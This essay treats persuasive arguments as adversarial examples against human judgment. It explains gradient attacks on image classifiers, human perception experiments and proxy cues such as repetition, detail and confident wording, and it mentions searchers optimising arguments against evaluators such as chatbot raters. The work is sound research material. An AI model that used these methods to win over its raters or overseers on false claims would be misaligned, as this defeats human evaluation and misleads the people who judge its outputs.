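# Persuasive Arguments as Adversarial Examples Against Human Judgment

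## Adversarial examples and the comparison with arguments

An adversarial example is an input found by search that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. The best-known ones are photographs that look ordinary to a person but that an image-recognition program mislabels, often with great confidence. Researchers first described them in 2013. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes similar weaknesses found since then in language models, robot controllers and Go programs stronger than any human player. Many of these programs perform very well on ordinary inputs, and their errors appear when someone searches for them.

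Like classifiers, people judge inputs, including arguments. A juror, a journal referee, or someone paid to rate a chatbot's answers has to decide whether an argument supports its conclusion, usually in limited time and partly from outward signs of quality. If someone produces many arguments and keeps the ones that convince, some of those may convince for reasons unrelated to being right. It is disputed whether people are vulnerable to this in the way classifiers are, a question the AI researchers Wei Dai, Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano discussed in 2018. The answer depends on exactly how the two cases are matched.

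The evaluator is the person, group or model that judges whether an argument supports its claim. The searcher is whoever or whatever generates arguments and selects them by their effect on the evaluator. A searcher need not intend harm. For example, a newsletter is a searcher if it sends two versions of an essay to a few hundred readers and then mails everyone the version that more of those readers agreed with.

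### How a search finds an adversarial example

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. An image classifier, for example, takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "dog". Engineers train it on many labelled pictures, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers fit the labels, rather than writing rules by hand. The loss measures how wrong an answer is, and it falls as the classifier gives the correct label a higher probability. For each parameter, the training procedure calculates how quickly the loss would rise or fall if the parameter increased slightly, then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The list of these rates for all the parameters is called the gradient.

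Classifiers also fail in ordinary ways. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that cannot correctly label a fish because it has never encountered one. An adversarial example is stranger because it can be a picture of a cat that the classifier mislabels despite correctly labelling a nearly identical one.

To make one, the searcher leaves the parameters alone and applies the gradient to the picture, asking which way to move each pixel so that the loss goes up. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the problem what is now its standard form:

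$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here *x* is the original picture as a list of pixel values, *y* its correct label, *θ* the parameters and *L* the loss. The change to the picture is *δ*, and *S* is the set of changes the searcher may make. In most image research, *S* contains every change that alters each pixel value by at most a small amount *ε*. The definition depends on this bound, because without it the searcher could paint a dog over the cat, and "dog" would then be the correct label. A change too small for people to notice does not alter the correct label.

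The standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), is an attack on the image classifier GoogLeNet using a photograph of a panda.

1. Give GoogLeNet the photograph and compute the loss for the correct label, "panda".
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel value. For each value, this tells the searcher whether a slightly higher number would raise or lower the loss.
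3. Throw away the size of each slope and keep only its sign, plus or minus.
4. Add 0.007 to every value with a plus and subtract 0.007 from every value with a minus. On the scale GoogLeNet uses internally, 0.007 is about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.
5. Give GoogLeNet the altered photograph. It now returns "gibbon", a label that the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) repeats in its account of the case.

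In symbols, the altered picture is *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*), where ∇ₓ*L* is the gradient from step 2. The attack takes one calculation, but it is crude. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that its inventors wanted speed and did not try to find the smallest change that would work.

Goodfellow and colleagues used arithmetic to explain how changing each pixel by one part in a few hundred can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Suppose that part of the classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If the searcher moves every value by *ε*, up or down to match the sign of its weight, the sum grows by *ε* × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With weights of around 0.01 (chosen only for illustration) and *ε* at 0.007,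 the sum moves by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size would typically move it by about 0.03, because most of the increases and decreases cancel out. The difference, a factor of nearly 400, comes entirely from knowing which way to change each value, which is why adversarial examples come from search and hardly ever from bad luck.

Stronger attacks repeat the step. Mądry and colleagues made many small changes, recalculating the gradient after each and bringing any pixel that had passed the bound back within it. They ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points for each of five test images, and the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. So the search quickly reaches something like an upper limit on the loss within the bound. Networks can also make these errors with high confidence. On handwritten digits, with a larger bound, Goodfellow and colleagues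 found that one neural network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### Predictive but fragile features

The arithmetic shows how the effects of many tiny changes add up, but it does not explain why a classifier gives weight to faint patterns that people cannot see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gave the most influential answer, which is that these patterns occur in the data and carry real information about the correct label. On this account, a training procedure that rewards only accuracy does not favor ears and tails over a texture that predicts the label equally well.

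They made this precise for the case of two classes, with the label *y* equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it is. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, that is, if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if some agreement survives the worst change that the searcher may make:

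$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in S}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

Ilyas and colleagues called a feature non-robust if it meets the condition for usefulness but not the one for robustness. Such a feature predicts the label in ordinary data but can indicate the wrong label when someone deliberately alters the picture.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each training picture was altered slightly so that an ordinary classifier would mislabel it, and its label was then changed to match the mistake. To a human, the resulting collection is full of wrong labels, such as dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog". A new classifier was trained only on these pictures and tested on normal, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right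 when the wrong classes had been picked at random. It still got 43.7% right when each class was always given the same wrong label, so that anything learned from the visible content would lead to wrong answers. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the unaltered collection gives 95.3%. The invisible alterations must therefore have carried patterns that help to recognise real cats and frogs.

The account also explains transfer, in which an adversarial example built against one classifier also fools another that was trained separately. Two classifiers that learn from similar pictures will pick up similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled collection, and the designs that learned most from it were also the ones most often fooled by adversarial examples built against the original classifier.

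Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, describe Ilyas and colleagues' account as widely accepted but incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues had themselves allowed for other causes in a footnote. Some adversarial examples exploit features that are predictive but fragile. Others, which Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs, exploit a quirk of one trained network that is not shared by a second network of the same design trained from a different random start. Bugs are also easily disturbed. When the researchers flipped, cropped or slightly rotated examples built to fool only one network, about 86% went back to their correct label, while about 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong one. Bugs made up a sizeable share of successful attacks when the permitted change was very small, but the attacks relied mostly on fragile features when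 larger changes were allowed.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, maintain that adversarial examples have no widely accepted explanation. They suggest that the cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. The features then overlap, so an attacker can slightly change many of them at once to activate a target feature that is not there. Small artificial networks with more overlap were more vulnerable, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of such training on overlap, and only with an indirect measure. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raised a different doubt. If fragile features were as useful as natural ones, a model should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. Other papers, however,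 continue to find evidence that fragile features matter in ordinary data. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports them throughout medical images, and *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes unaltered photographs in which they mislead standard classifiers. Fragile features seem to explain a large part of the phenomenon, but probably not all of it.

Progress in making classifiers robust has been slow. The main method is adversarial training, in which engineers generate attacks during training and teach the classifier the right answer to each. In 2017 the best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled figures for the 186 models on a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, the newest of which dates from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack,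 and the best figure on ImageNet, a larger collection of more realistic photographs, is 62.12%. Robustness also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, where these two models score 93.6% and 78.8%, compared with 99.5% and 91.0% for the best classifiers that were not made robust. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the state of the field, call robustness to small bounded changes "largely unsolved to this day". *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tests robust ImageNet models and concludes that even a classifier that resists attack does not necessarily categorize images as people do.

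*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% however large the models grow, and estimates from a small test that human accuracy on the attacked pictures would level off there too. The people gave answers that didn't match the original labels because some attacks had changed the pictures so much that those labels no longer fit. An attack counts as a success only if the right answer stays the same, and this condition matters just as much for arguments.

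### What corresponds to what

| Image classification | Judging an argument |
|---|---|
| A picture | An argument for some claim |
| The correct label | Whether the claim is true |
| The classifier | The evaluator |
| The loss | Persuasiveness, when the claim is false |
| A limit on how far each pixel may change | No agreed counterpart |
| A predictive but fragile feature | A proxy cue |

The row on persuasiveness carries a condition because persuading someone is not in itself an error. Write *c* for the claim, *a* for an argument in its favour, and *A* for all the arguments the searcher could produce. The searcher's problem is then

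$$\max_{a \in A} \; \Pr(\text{evaluator accepts } c \mid a).$$

A higher probability means the evaluator is better informed if *c* is true and more likely to be wrong if *c* is false. In the false case, the expression plays the same role as the loss in the panda example. A searcher who aims only to persuade, and neither knows nor cares which claims are true, therefore attacks the evaluator on exactly the claims that are false. The false acceptance rate is the share of arguments for false claims that an evaluator accepts. It corresponds to a classifier's error rate under attack, and both rates depend on how hard somebody has searched.

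Psychologists have documented several proxy cues, which are features, such as fluency or detail, that usually accompany sound arguments but do not make them sound. The definitions of Ilyas and colleagues apply to these cues almost word for word. A proxy cue is useful because it correlates with truth across the arguments people ordinarily meet, and fragile because a writer can add it to an argument without making the claim any truer. For example, a hurried reader might face 100 essays, 50 for true claims and 50 for false ones, and accept every claim whose essay cites detailed sources. If 40 of the essays for true claims and 10 of the essays for false claims cite such sources, the reader judges 80 of the 100 claims correctly, with a false acceptance rate of 20%, so the habit is sensible. If every author defending a false claim then learns to add detailed sources, a reader with the same habit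 accepts all 50 false claims and judges only 40 of the 100 correctly, which is worse than guessing at random.

A person's good record on ordinary arguments is little evidence that they will judge correctly when someone has selected the arguments for their persuasiveness. Davis (2024) makes the same point about AI systems in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, arguing that even if a function judges natural inputs correctly almost every time, it is unsafe to run an enormous search for inputs that it scores highly.

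The comparison is weakest at the pixel limit, which has no counterpart for arguments. Researchers limit the change to a picture because a large change can alter what the picture shows. Rando and colleagues observe that attacks meant to draw harmful text out of language models have no such natural limit, since the harmful text is unacceptable whatever the input was. Arguments are similar. A false claim stays false however the searcher argues for it, so the searcher may rewrite everything, change the evidence, or start again from a different premise. This leaves far more room to search. The image problem was manageable because engineers could train and test against a small, well-defined set of changes, and arguments offer no such set.

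Persuasive arguments are harder to search for than adversarial images. An attacker can change each number in an image by a tiny amount and compute a gradient for it through the classifier, but words can't be changed by tiny amounts. Rando and colleagues report that automatic optimisation over text is inefficient, tends to produce gibberish, and finds less effective attacks on language models than people do by hand. No gradient is available for a human evaluator, so the searcher has to write candidate arguments, try them, and keep what works, and each trial takes time and money. The FAR.AI essay raises the possibility that people have adversarial examples too, and that these are harder to find only because experiments on people are expensive and nobody can read off what goes on inside a brain. The essay offers this as a guess, and the comparison alone cannot establish it.

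How much people's weaknesses overlap is also uncertain. Most people probably respond to some of the same cues, and if so, an argument that persuades a small test group will persuade many others. Weaknesses peculiar to one person would behave more like the adversarial bugs of Crawford and colleagues, and an argument found to exploit them would not work on other people.

### When an argument is adversarial

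An argument is adversarial when its claim is false, when the evaluator accepts it but would reject it on fuller examination, and when it was selected for its effect on evaluators. Fuller examination means the same evaluator looking at the same argument with more time, access to the sources and, where the subject calls for it, help from specialists. This requirement excludes cases where a careful argument from the best evidence of its day reached a false conclusion and no examination available at the time would have exposed the error. In those cases the evidence was at fault, not the evaluator's judgement. An evaluator's blind spot is a kind of argument for false claims that the evaluator reliably accepts but would reject on fuller examination.

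Applying the definition requires knowing the correct answer. Anyone can see that the altered photograph still shows a panda, but there may be nobody who can say with confidence whether a claim about tax policy is true. Experimenters therefore mostly have to use questions whose answers they already know.

The definition excludes several common ways of being wrong or misled, such as honest mistakes. For example, a shop owner might accidentally add one column of figures twice and tell her bank that sales have doubled. The loan officer believes her, though checking the sums would have revealed the error. The claim is false and the loan officer is wrong to accept it, but nobody chose the argument for its power to persuade loan officers.

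Suppose a man selling a car falsely tells a buyer that it has never been in an accident. The buyer reasons correctly from a false claim. This is an ordinary lie, told once to one person, and it involves no selection among arguments. If the seller instead tries twenty histories of the car on successive visitors and keeps the one that most of them believe, he is selecting for persuasiveness.

A defence lawyer whose client is innocent may present only the evidence in his favour, all of it accurate. Her speech is one-sided, and she may have polished it for effect, but a jury that accepts it comes to believe something true. If the client is guilty, she might test several closing speeches on mock jurors and keep the one that most often wins an acquittal. That speech could well be adversarial even if every sentence in it is true, because a jury with the whole file and enough time would convict.

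Selection can turn ordinary material into an adversarial argument, as in the car and courtroom examples, and it can do the same to honest mistakes. If a website ranks a thousand sincere essays by how many readers they convince, the mistaken essays near the top will tend to have the mistakes that are hardest to notice, even though no author meant to hide anything.

How far such selection can go depends on a few factors. Search strength is how strongly arguments have been selected. One can measure it by the number of candidates tried or in bits (keeping the best of 1,024 candidates amounts to ten bits). Query access is what the searcher can observe of the evaluator's responses, and how often. The lawyer gets a single verdict from the real jury, when it is too late to change the speech. A surrogate model is a model of the evaluator on which the searcher tests arguments instead of on the evaluator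 itself, and the mock jurors are a human version of one. Transfer is how well a picture or argument found by searching against one evaluator works on another. In the lawyer's case, it is how well a speech chosen because it worked on the mock jury works on the real one.

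## Images and sounds built to mislead human perception

Nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain, so researchers who want adversarial examples for people build them against artificial networks and then test whether they also mislead people. For pictures this works to some degree, depending on what counts as being misled. A person may lean slightly towards the intended answer when forced to choose between two, plainly see a dog in what started as a photograph of a frog, or keep giving the wrong answer after looking for as long as they like. Researchers have good evidence of slight leanings and brief misperceptions, but little evidence of lasting errors.

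### Small biases in forced choices

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) searched for changes to photographs that would fool ten image classifiers at once, because an image that fools many networks is more likely to fool one not used in the search. They gave each network an extra layer that blurs a picture towards its edges, as the eye does, so the search could not exploit detail people don't see. The photographs showed cats, dogs, spiders, snakes, broccoli and cabbages. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, roughly thirty times the change in the panda example. People could notice the alteration, but with time to look they generally still recognised the animal or vegetable.

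The 38 participants saw each picture for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of a high-contrast random pattern. They then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Elsayed and colleagues kept the exposure short for two reasons. People make mistakes on ordinary photographs when they see them so briefly, so even a weak influence shows up in the error rate. The short exposure also leaves the brain little time for feedback, in which later stages of visual processing revise earlier ones, and the ten networks had no such feedback.

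Any visible change to a picture might cause mistakes, so Elsayed and colleagues also made control images by turning each alteration upside down before adding it. They counted each participant once for every pair of categories the participant judged, which gave 91 cases. Accuracy was lower on the adversarial images than on clean ones in 69 cases, and lower than on the control images in 61. A later paper by several of the same researchers, apparently using the same data, reports that adversarial images increased errors by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control images. Adversarial images of the same kind succeeded against two other classifiers 57% to 89% of the time.

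In another condition, both answer choices were wrong. For example, participants might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the targeted animal more than half the time, which image degradation alone would not explain, but this bias was statistically reliable only in their quicker responses.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 steps. In each of three main experiments, with 389, 396 and 389 people, participants chose between two nearly identical versions of one photograph. For example, both pictures might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants were asked in some trials which picture looked more like a cat, and in others which looked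 more like a truck. Their answers changed with the question, so they were not just picking the cleaner picture.

The effect was small but reliable. With a change of 2 steps, people chose as the networks predicted on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that had played no part in making the images did so on 85.3%. Averaged over all sizes of change, people chose as predicted 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance in the three experiments. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed participants single pictures with the largest change and asked what was in them, participants made relatively few errors. The experiments therefore show that the changes biased people's choices when the photograph itself gave no reason to prefer either answer.

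Forced-choice tests can also make people's judgments look more like those of networks than they are. Zhou and Firestone (2019) reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people reliably anticipate the labels machines give to many kinds of adversarial image, including patterns that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) disputed the significance of this result in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They found weak agreement that varied greatly between people and images, and attributed much of it to educated guesses based on colour and the short list of permitted answers. When they controlled for these cues, agreement fell to near chance. Veerabadran and colleagues' near-identical pairs leave less room for such guessing, so their small effect is better evidence of a shared sensitivity than the larger agreement in some earlier work.

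### Pictures that people see as something else

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got far larger effects by changing the network that guided the search. They used classifiers that had gone through adversarial training, reasoning that a network that ignores invisible patterns must rely on features closer to the ones people use. An attack on such a network has to alter those features, so it may also work on people.

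They measured the size of a change by squaring the change in every pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. They allowed changes of up to 30. Two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart on this measure, and people can still recognise what a picture shows after random changes of up to 30. A change of 30 spread evenly over a picture would move each pixel value by about 20 on a scale of 0 to 255, but the search can concentrate the change where it has the most effect.

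The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no pattern flashed afterwards, and chose among nine kinds of animal. When Gaziv and colleagues changed pictures only to disrupt recognition, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original photograph. When they changed pictures to make people see a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected by chance. Changes of the same size had almost no effect when they were built against ordinary classifiers or made by blending in a real photograph of the target animal. Disrupting people's recognition still typically took a change about twice as large as disrupting the networks' recognition.

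Participants agreed on one animal out of nine 60% of the time, which is too often for them to have been choosing arbitrarily among equally poor options. Most seem to have seen the intended animal. Gaziv and colleagues did not ask participants how sure they were, so their confidence can only be inferred from the pattern of answers.

It is less clear that the participants were wrong. Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it differed from the original photograph's label, but a change of this size can add something new to the picture. *L-WISE* (2024), a study of how to help people learn visual categories, calls the features that such changes introduce "hallucinations", meaning objects that both the network and human viewers detect but that were not in the original photograph. The study altered images to strengthen the correct category rather than a wrong one, which made them easier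 for people to classify, and one altered image shows the outline of an extra antelope in the foreground. Someone who reports a faint but visible antelope is describing the altered picture accurately. Gaziv and colleagues' result is strong evidence that a modest, targeted change can control what people see, but weaker evidence that people misjudge what is in front of them.

Their success also does not make robust classifiers reliable models of human perception. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used an image generator to find 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust classifiers confidently disagreed, with one labeling a picture a lion, for example, and the other a garbage truck. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures where it was one of the two. The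 average had to be 50%, because every choice matched exactly one of the two classifiers, but none of the four stood out as more human-like than the others. The majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people looking at the same picture agreed 81.3% of the time.

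People also differ in how they read ambiguous images. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated handwritten digits that lay on the border between two answers for a network, then collected 116,715 judgements of them from 246 people. Participants disagreed to some extent on more than half of the digits. The researchers then adjusted networks to fit individual participants, which improved prediction for 241 of the 246, and used these networks to generate digits that two particular people would read differently. These digits produced the intended disagreement more often than a random baseline. Neither person is mistaken, because a digit halfway between a 3 and a 5 has no correct reading. But the experiment suggests that what sways a viewer is partly personal, which would limit transfer between people.

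### How much ordinary speech people can mishear

These experiments, like familiar optical illusions, show that some vulnerable inputs exist. In *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, Guan and Valiant (2019) asked how common such inputs are. They used the McGurk effect, in which seeing a speaker's lips changes what a listener hears. If the sound is "baa" but the lips form "vaa", many people hear "vaa" or "gaa". Guan and Valiant kept the original sound and replaced the video.

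1. They tested pairs of speech sounds on ten people and found ten consonants that mismatched lips could disguise.
2. They drew 200 words from the 10,000 most common in a large collection of novels, in proportion to how often each occurs. Of these, 147 contained a vulnerable consonant, and they made a mismatched video for each.
3. Twenty new listeners wrote down what they heard, with up to three plays per clip. They got 10.0% of the words wrong from the sound alone and 24.8% wrong with the mismatched video. For 17% of all 200 words, the video raised the error rate by more than 30% (apparently percentage points).
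4. They then dubbed short sentences from *Little Women* and showed them once each to people recruited online. Errors rose from 13.4% with the original video to 32.8% with the mismatched one.

The video raised the error rate by more than 10% for 23 sentences. The paper gives the number of sentences sampled as 300 in one place and 200 in another, so the share of vulnerable sentences is either 7.7% or 11.5%. Either figure is a minimum, because Guan and Valiant made videos only for sentences they expected to work.

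Many of these mistakes are plain misperceptions. One listener heard "I can't bear saints" as "I can't wear skates". Others wrote down nonsense, which suggests they knew something was wrong. The published confidence ratings cover only people who got a sentence right, so they don't measure how sure the mistaken listeners were. Among those who got it right, average uncertainty rose from 19.4% to 42.9%.

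Guan and Valiant point out that their videos are not adversarial examples in the classic sense, because a dubbed clip is not a tiny change to anything people ordinarily encounter. The effect still fits the idea of a proxy cue well. Lip movements normally match the sound, so watching them helps people understand speech in a noisy room, but it misleads them when somebody has edited the lip movements.

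They also looked for words that behaved like a recording that became famous in 2018 because some people heard "Laurel" in it and others "Yanny". They picked the 50 words out of 5,000 whose sound patterns most resembled the original, slowed them down and reduced the low frequencies, then tested the five most promising on 15 people. Listeners disagreed about what they heard in all five. Slowed-down "worlds" sounded like "worlds" to five people, "nights" or "lights" to six, and something like "yikes" to the other four. Most people had thought the original was a fluke, but this modest search found five more examples, though that is not many out of 5,000 words.

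### Whether the errors survive a longer look

Most of the pictures in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment did not fool people who had unlimited time. Four of the six participants who briefly saw one altered spider called it a snake, and a follow-up survey let 13 people look at it for as long as they liked. In a separate untimed version of the cat-and-dog task, with 50 people, Veerabadran and colleagues found error rates of 13.5% on the adversarial images and 8.9% on the controls. The difference therefore persisted without a time limit, but they concede that the alterations may have covered parts of the animals that people needed to see. Gaziv and colleagues got much the same results at every viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds. This rules out the explanation that their images work only when seen very briefly, but it is little evidence of how they would affect someone who studies a picture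 for a minute.

Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations for why unhurried viewers resist adversarial images. Feedback in the brain may make people robust, or unhurried people may be just as vulnerable, but to different images that a search against networks without feedback cannot find. These experiments can't separate the two explanations, because none of the searches ran against an unhurried viewer. The images' failure to transfer to unhurried viewers is therefore weak evidence that no such image would fool them.

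The McGurk effect is the best example of an error that lasts. Listeners in the word experiment could play a clip three times and still made more than twice as many mistakes as with sound alone. The effect persists even in people who know how it works. Replaying the clip does not remove the misleading cue, but listeners can remove it by examining the clip in a different way, such as with their eyes closed.

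### What carries over to arguments

Someone searching for misleading inputs can influence people without testing anything on them, provided that the surrogate model resembles them closely enough. This should hold for text as well as pictures, although it doesn't establish how close the resemblance must be. Everyday skill at recognising frogs and dogs did not protect Gaziv and colleagues' participants.

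In his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who worked on both Elsayed and colleagues' paper and Veerabadran and colleagues' paper, said he fears video, sound and text generated to manipulate one particular person, and that the image results make him worry more. Those results support his fear only slightly. The bias he described was 2 to 3% at the smallest change, and it appeared where the photograph gave people no reason to prefer either answer. The closest parallel in argument is a reader who already finds the evidence evenly balanced. Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether such changes could affect judgments of something less physical than looking like a cat, such as how trustworthy a politician seems.

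The participants didn't have to follow a chain of reasoning either. Neither their errors made in a fifth of a second nor people's resistance to altered photographs shows whether people would catch a bad inference in an argument they can reread and check.

Experimenters can use arguments to measure lasting errors of judgment, which they can hardly do with pictures. Elsayed and colleagues noted that the correct label for an altered photograph comes from people looking at it without hurry, so an image that permanently fooled everyone would count as a picture of whatever they saw in it. An argument can be about a claim whose truth is known independently of its readers, so they can be shown to be wrong even if they all stay persuaded.

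The McGurk effect also suggests that rereading an argument may be a poor way to check it. Someone who accepted a claim because the essay was fluent and detailed will find it just as fluent and detailed the second time. If those qualities are what persuade readers, rereading alone should leave about as many people convinced as before, while a summary of the same argument without them should convince fewer.

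## Surface features that make a flawed argument seem sound

Rereading an argument can make its claims seem truer simply because they are repeated. Repetition is one of several proxy cues that psychologists have tested by adding them to a text without changing its merits. If people then rate the text more highly, they are responding to the cue. Most of the effects are small, and some disappear among people who know the subject.

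### Ease of reading and repetition

A coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one, so ease of reading is some evidence that an argument makes sense. But people are better at noticing this ease than at working out where it came from, according to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*. They judge a claim more likely to be true when the colour of its text stands out from the background, just as they do when its reasoning is coherent. A writer can therefore make a false claim more believable just by changing how it is presented.

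Repetition also makes a claim easier to take in, because people process familiar sentences faster. It ordinarily accompanies truth, since several people who have not spoken to each other are more likely to agree on a true account than on the same false one. Hassan and Barber (2021) suggest in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* that people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth because the two often occur together. Ease is an unreliable sign when the repetition comes from one source, such as an advertiser who buys the same slot every night.

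The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to judge a statement truer if they have encountered it before. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes one of the first experiments on the effect, in which Hasher and colleagues asked people to rate true statements and false ones, such as the claim that divorce occurs only in technically advanced societies. Two and four weeks later, the participants rated lists that mixed repeated statements with new ones. They rated the repeated statements truer than the new ones, whether or not the statements were true.

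Repeating a statement tends to make people rate it as truer. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, people would rate a repeated statement above a new one in about 60% of random comparisons, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some unsuccessful experiments were never published, and the estimate corrects for this. An earlier meta-analysis of 51 studies put the effect slightly higher, between about 0.4 and 0.5. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth rose with the number of showings.

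The effect of repetition depends heavily on what people do when they first read a statement. It was 0.47 among people who simply read the statements and 0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, among those who judged whether each one was true. Evaluating an argument properly the first time therefore probably gives good protection to someone who rereads it the same day, although Ye and colleagues report that this protection seems to wear off after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. Signs that a particular statement was false worked much better, and on average they led people to rate the repeated statement as less true than new ones.

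Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which the effect of repetition persisted among participants who knew the relevant facts and among participants who had a financial incentive to be accurate. The effect was smaller for news headlines, at 0.17, perhaps because many headline studies did not choose items that readers would consider as likely to be true as false. Repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable.

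Nearly all of this evidence concerns single sentences. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* notes that most studies use trivia, and Ye and colleagues found that only 12 of 366 results involved what they classed as claims, such as opinions and marketing. The findings apply most directly to an argument's premises. A reader who has seen a false premise many times may accept it without checking, even if they examine the rest of the argument carefully.

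### Length, detail and confident wording

Writing a long, detailed explanation usually takes some knowledge, and each specific detail gives a critic something to check. Length is therefore a sensible cue to soundness when details are hard to invent. But a fluent writer can invent them easily, and anyone with a language model can add another paragraph with almost no effort.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) tested whether longer explanations help readers judge answers. Participants saw answers to questions, with explanations of varying length written by language models, and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. If the extra sentences had given participants useful evidence, their ability to tell the two apart should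 have improved.

Other experiments had similar results. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, found that 322 people judged longer explanations of psychological findings more satisfying. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* describes earlier work in which people preferred explanations that listed more causes, and explanations that merely named the phenomenon. For example, telling a patient that he sleeps badly because he has insomnia names the problem without explaining it.

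An explanation can also make readers feel they understand something when they can't apply that understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how the language model GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% over 700 questions, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

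Confident wording is an even easier cue to produce. People who know an answer tend to sound sure of it, and honest people who don't know tend to admit doubt, so listeners have good reason to consider how certain a speaker sounds. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* also varied how certain the answers sounded, from "I am not sure" through "I am somewhat sure" to highly confident wording. Each step up made participants more confident in the answer. In all three experiments, the data were more than 100 times likelier if wording mattered than if it did not.

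*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* treats relying on confident wording as appropriate use of a verbal cue, which it is if a model sounds sure only when it is likely to be right. But the researchers could change the wording without changing the answer, and so can anyone else. Confident wording is also less risky for a writer than false details, which a reader can check and find to be wrong.

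### Technical language, neuroscience and equations

Technical terms let specialists be exact, and people who use them correctly have usually studied the subject. Outsiders often can't tell whether someone is using the terms correctly, or whether the science behind them is relevant to the conclusion. Psychologists have studied this problem most closely in arguments that use neuroscience.

The best-known experiments, by Weisberg and colleagues in 2008, used 18 psychological findings, each with a good and a bad explanation. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one of these items, the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one was that people make more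 mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants saw versions with an added statement that brain scans link the effect to frontal-lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. That link doesn't explain why people overestimate, so it improves neither explanation.

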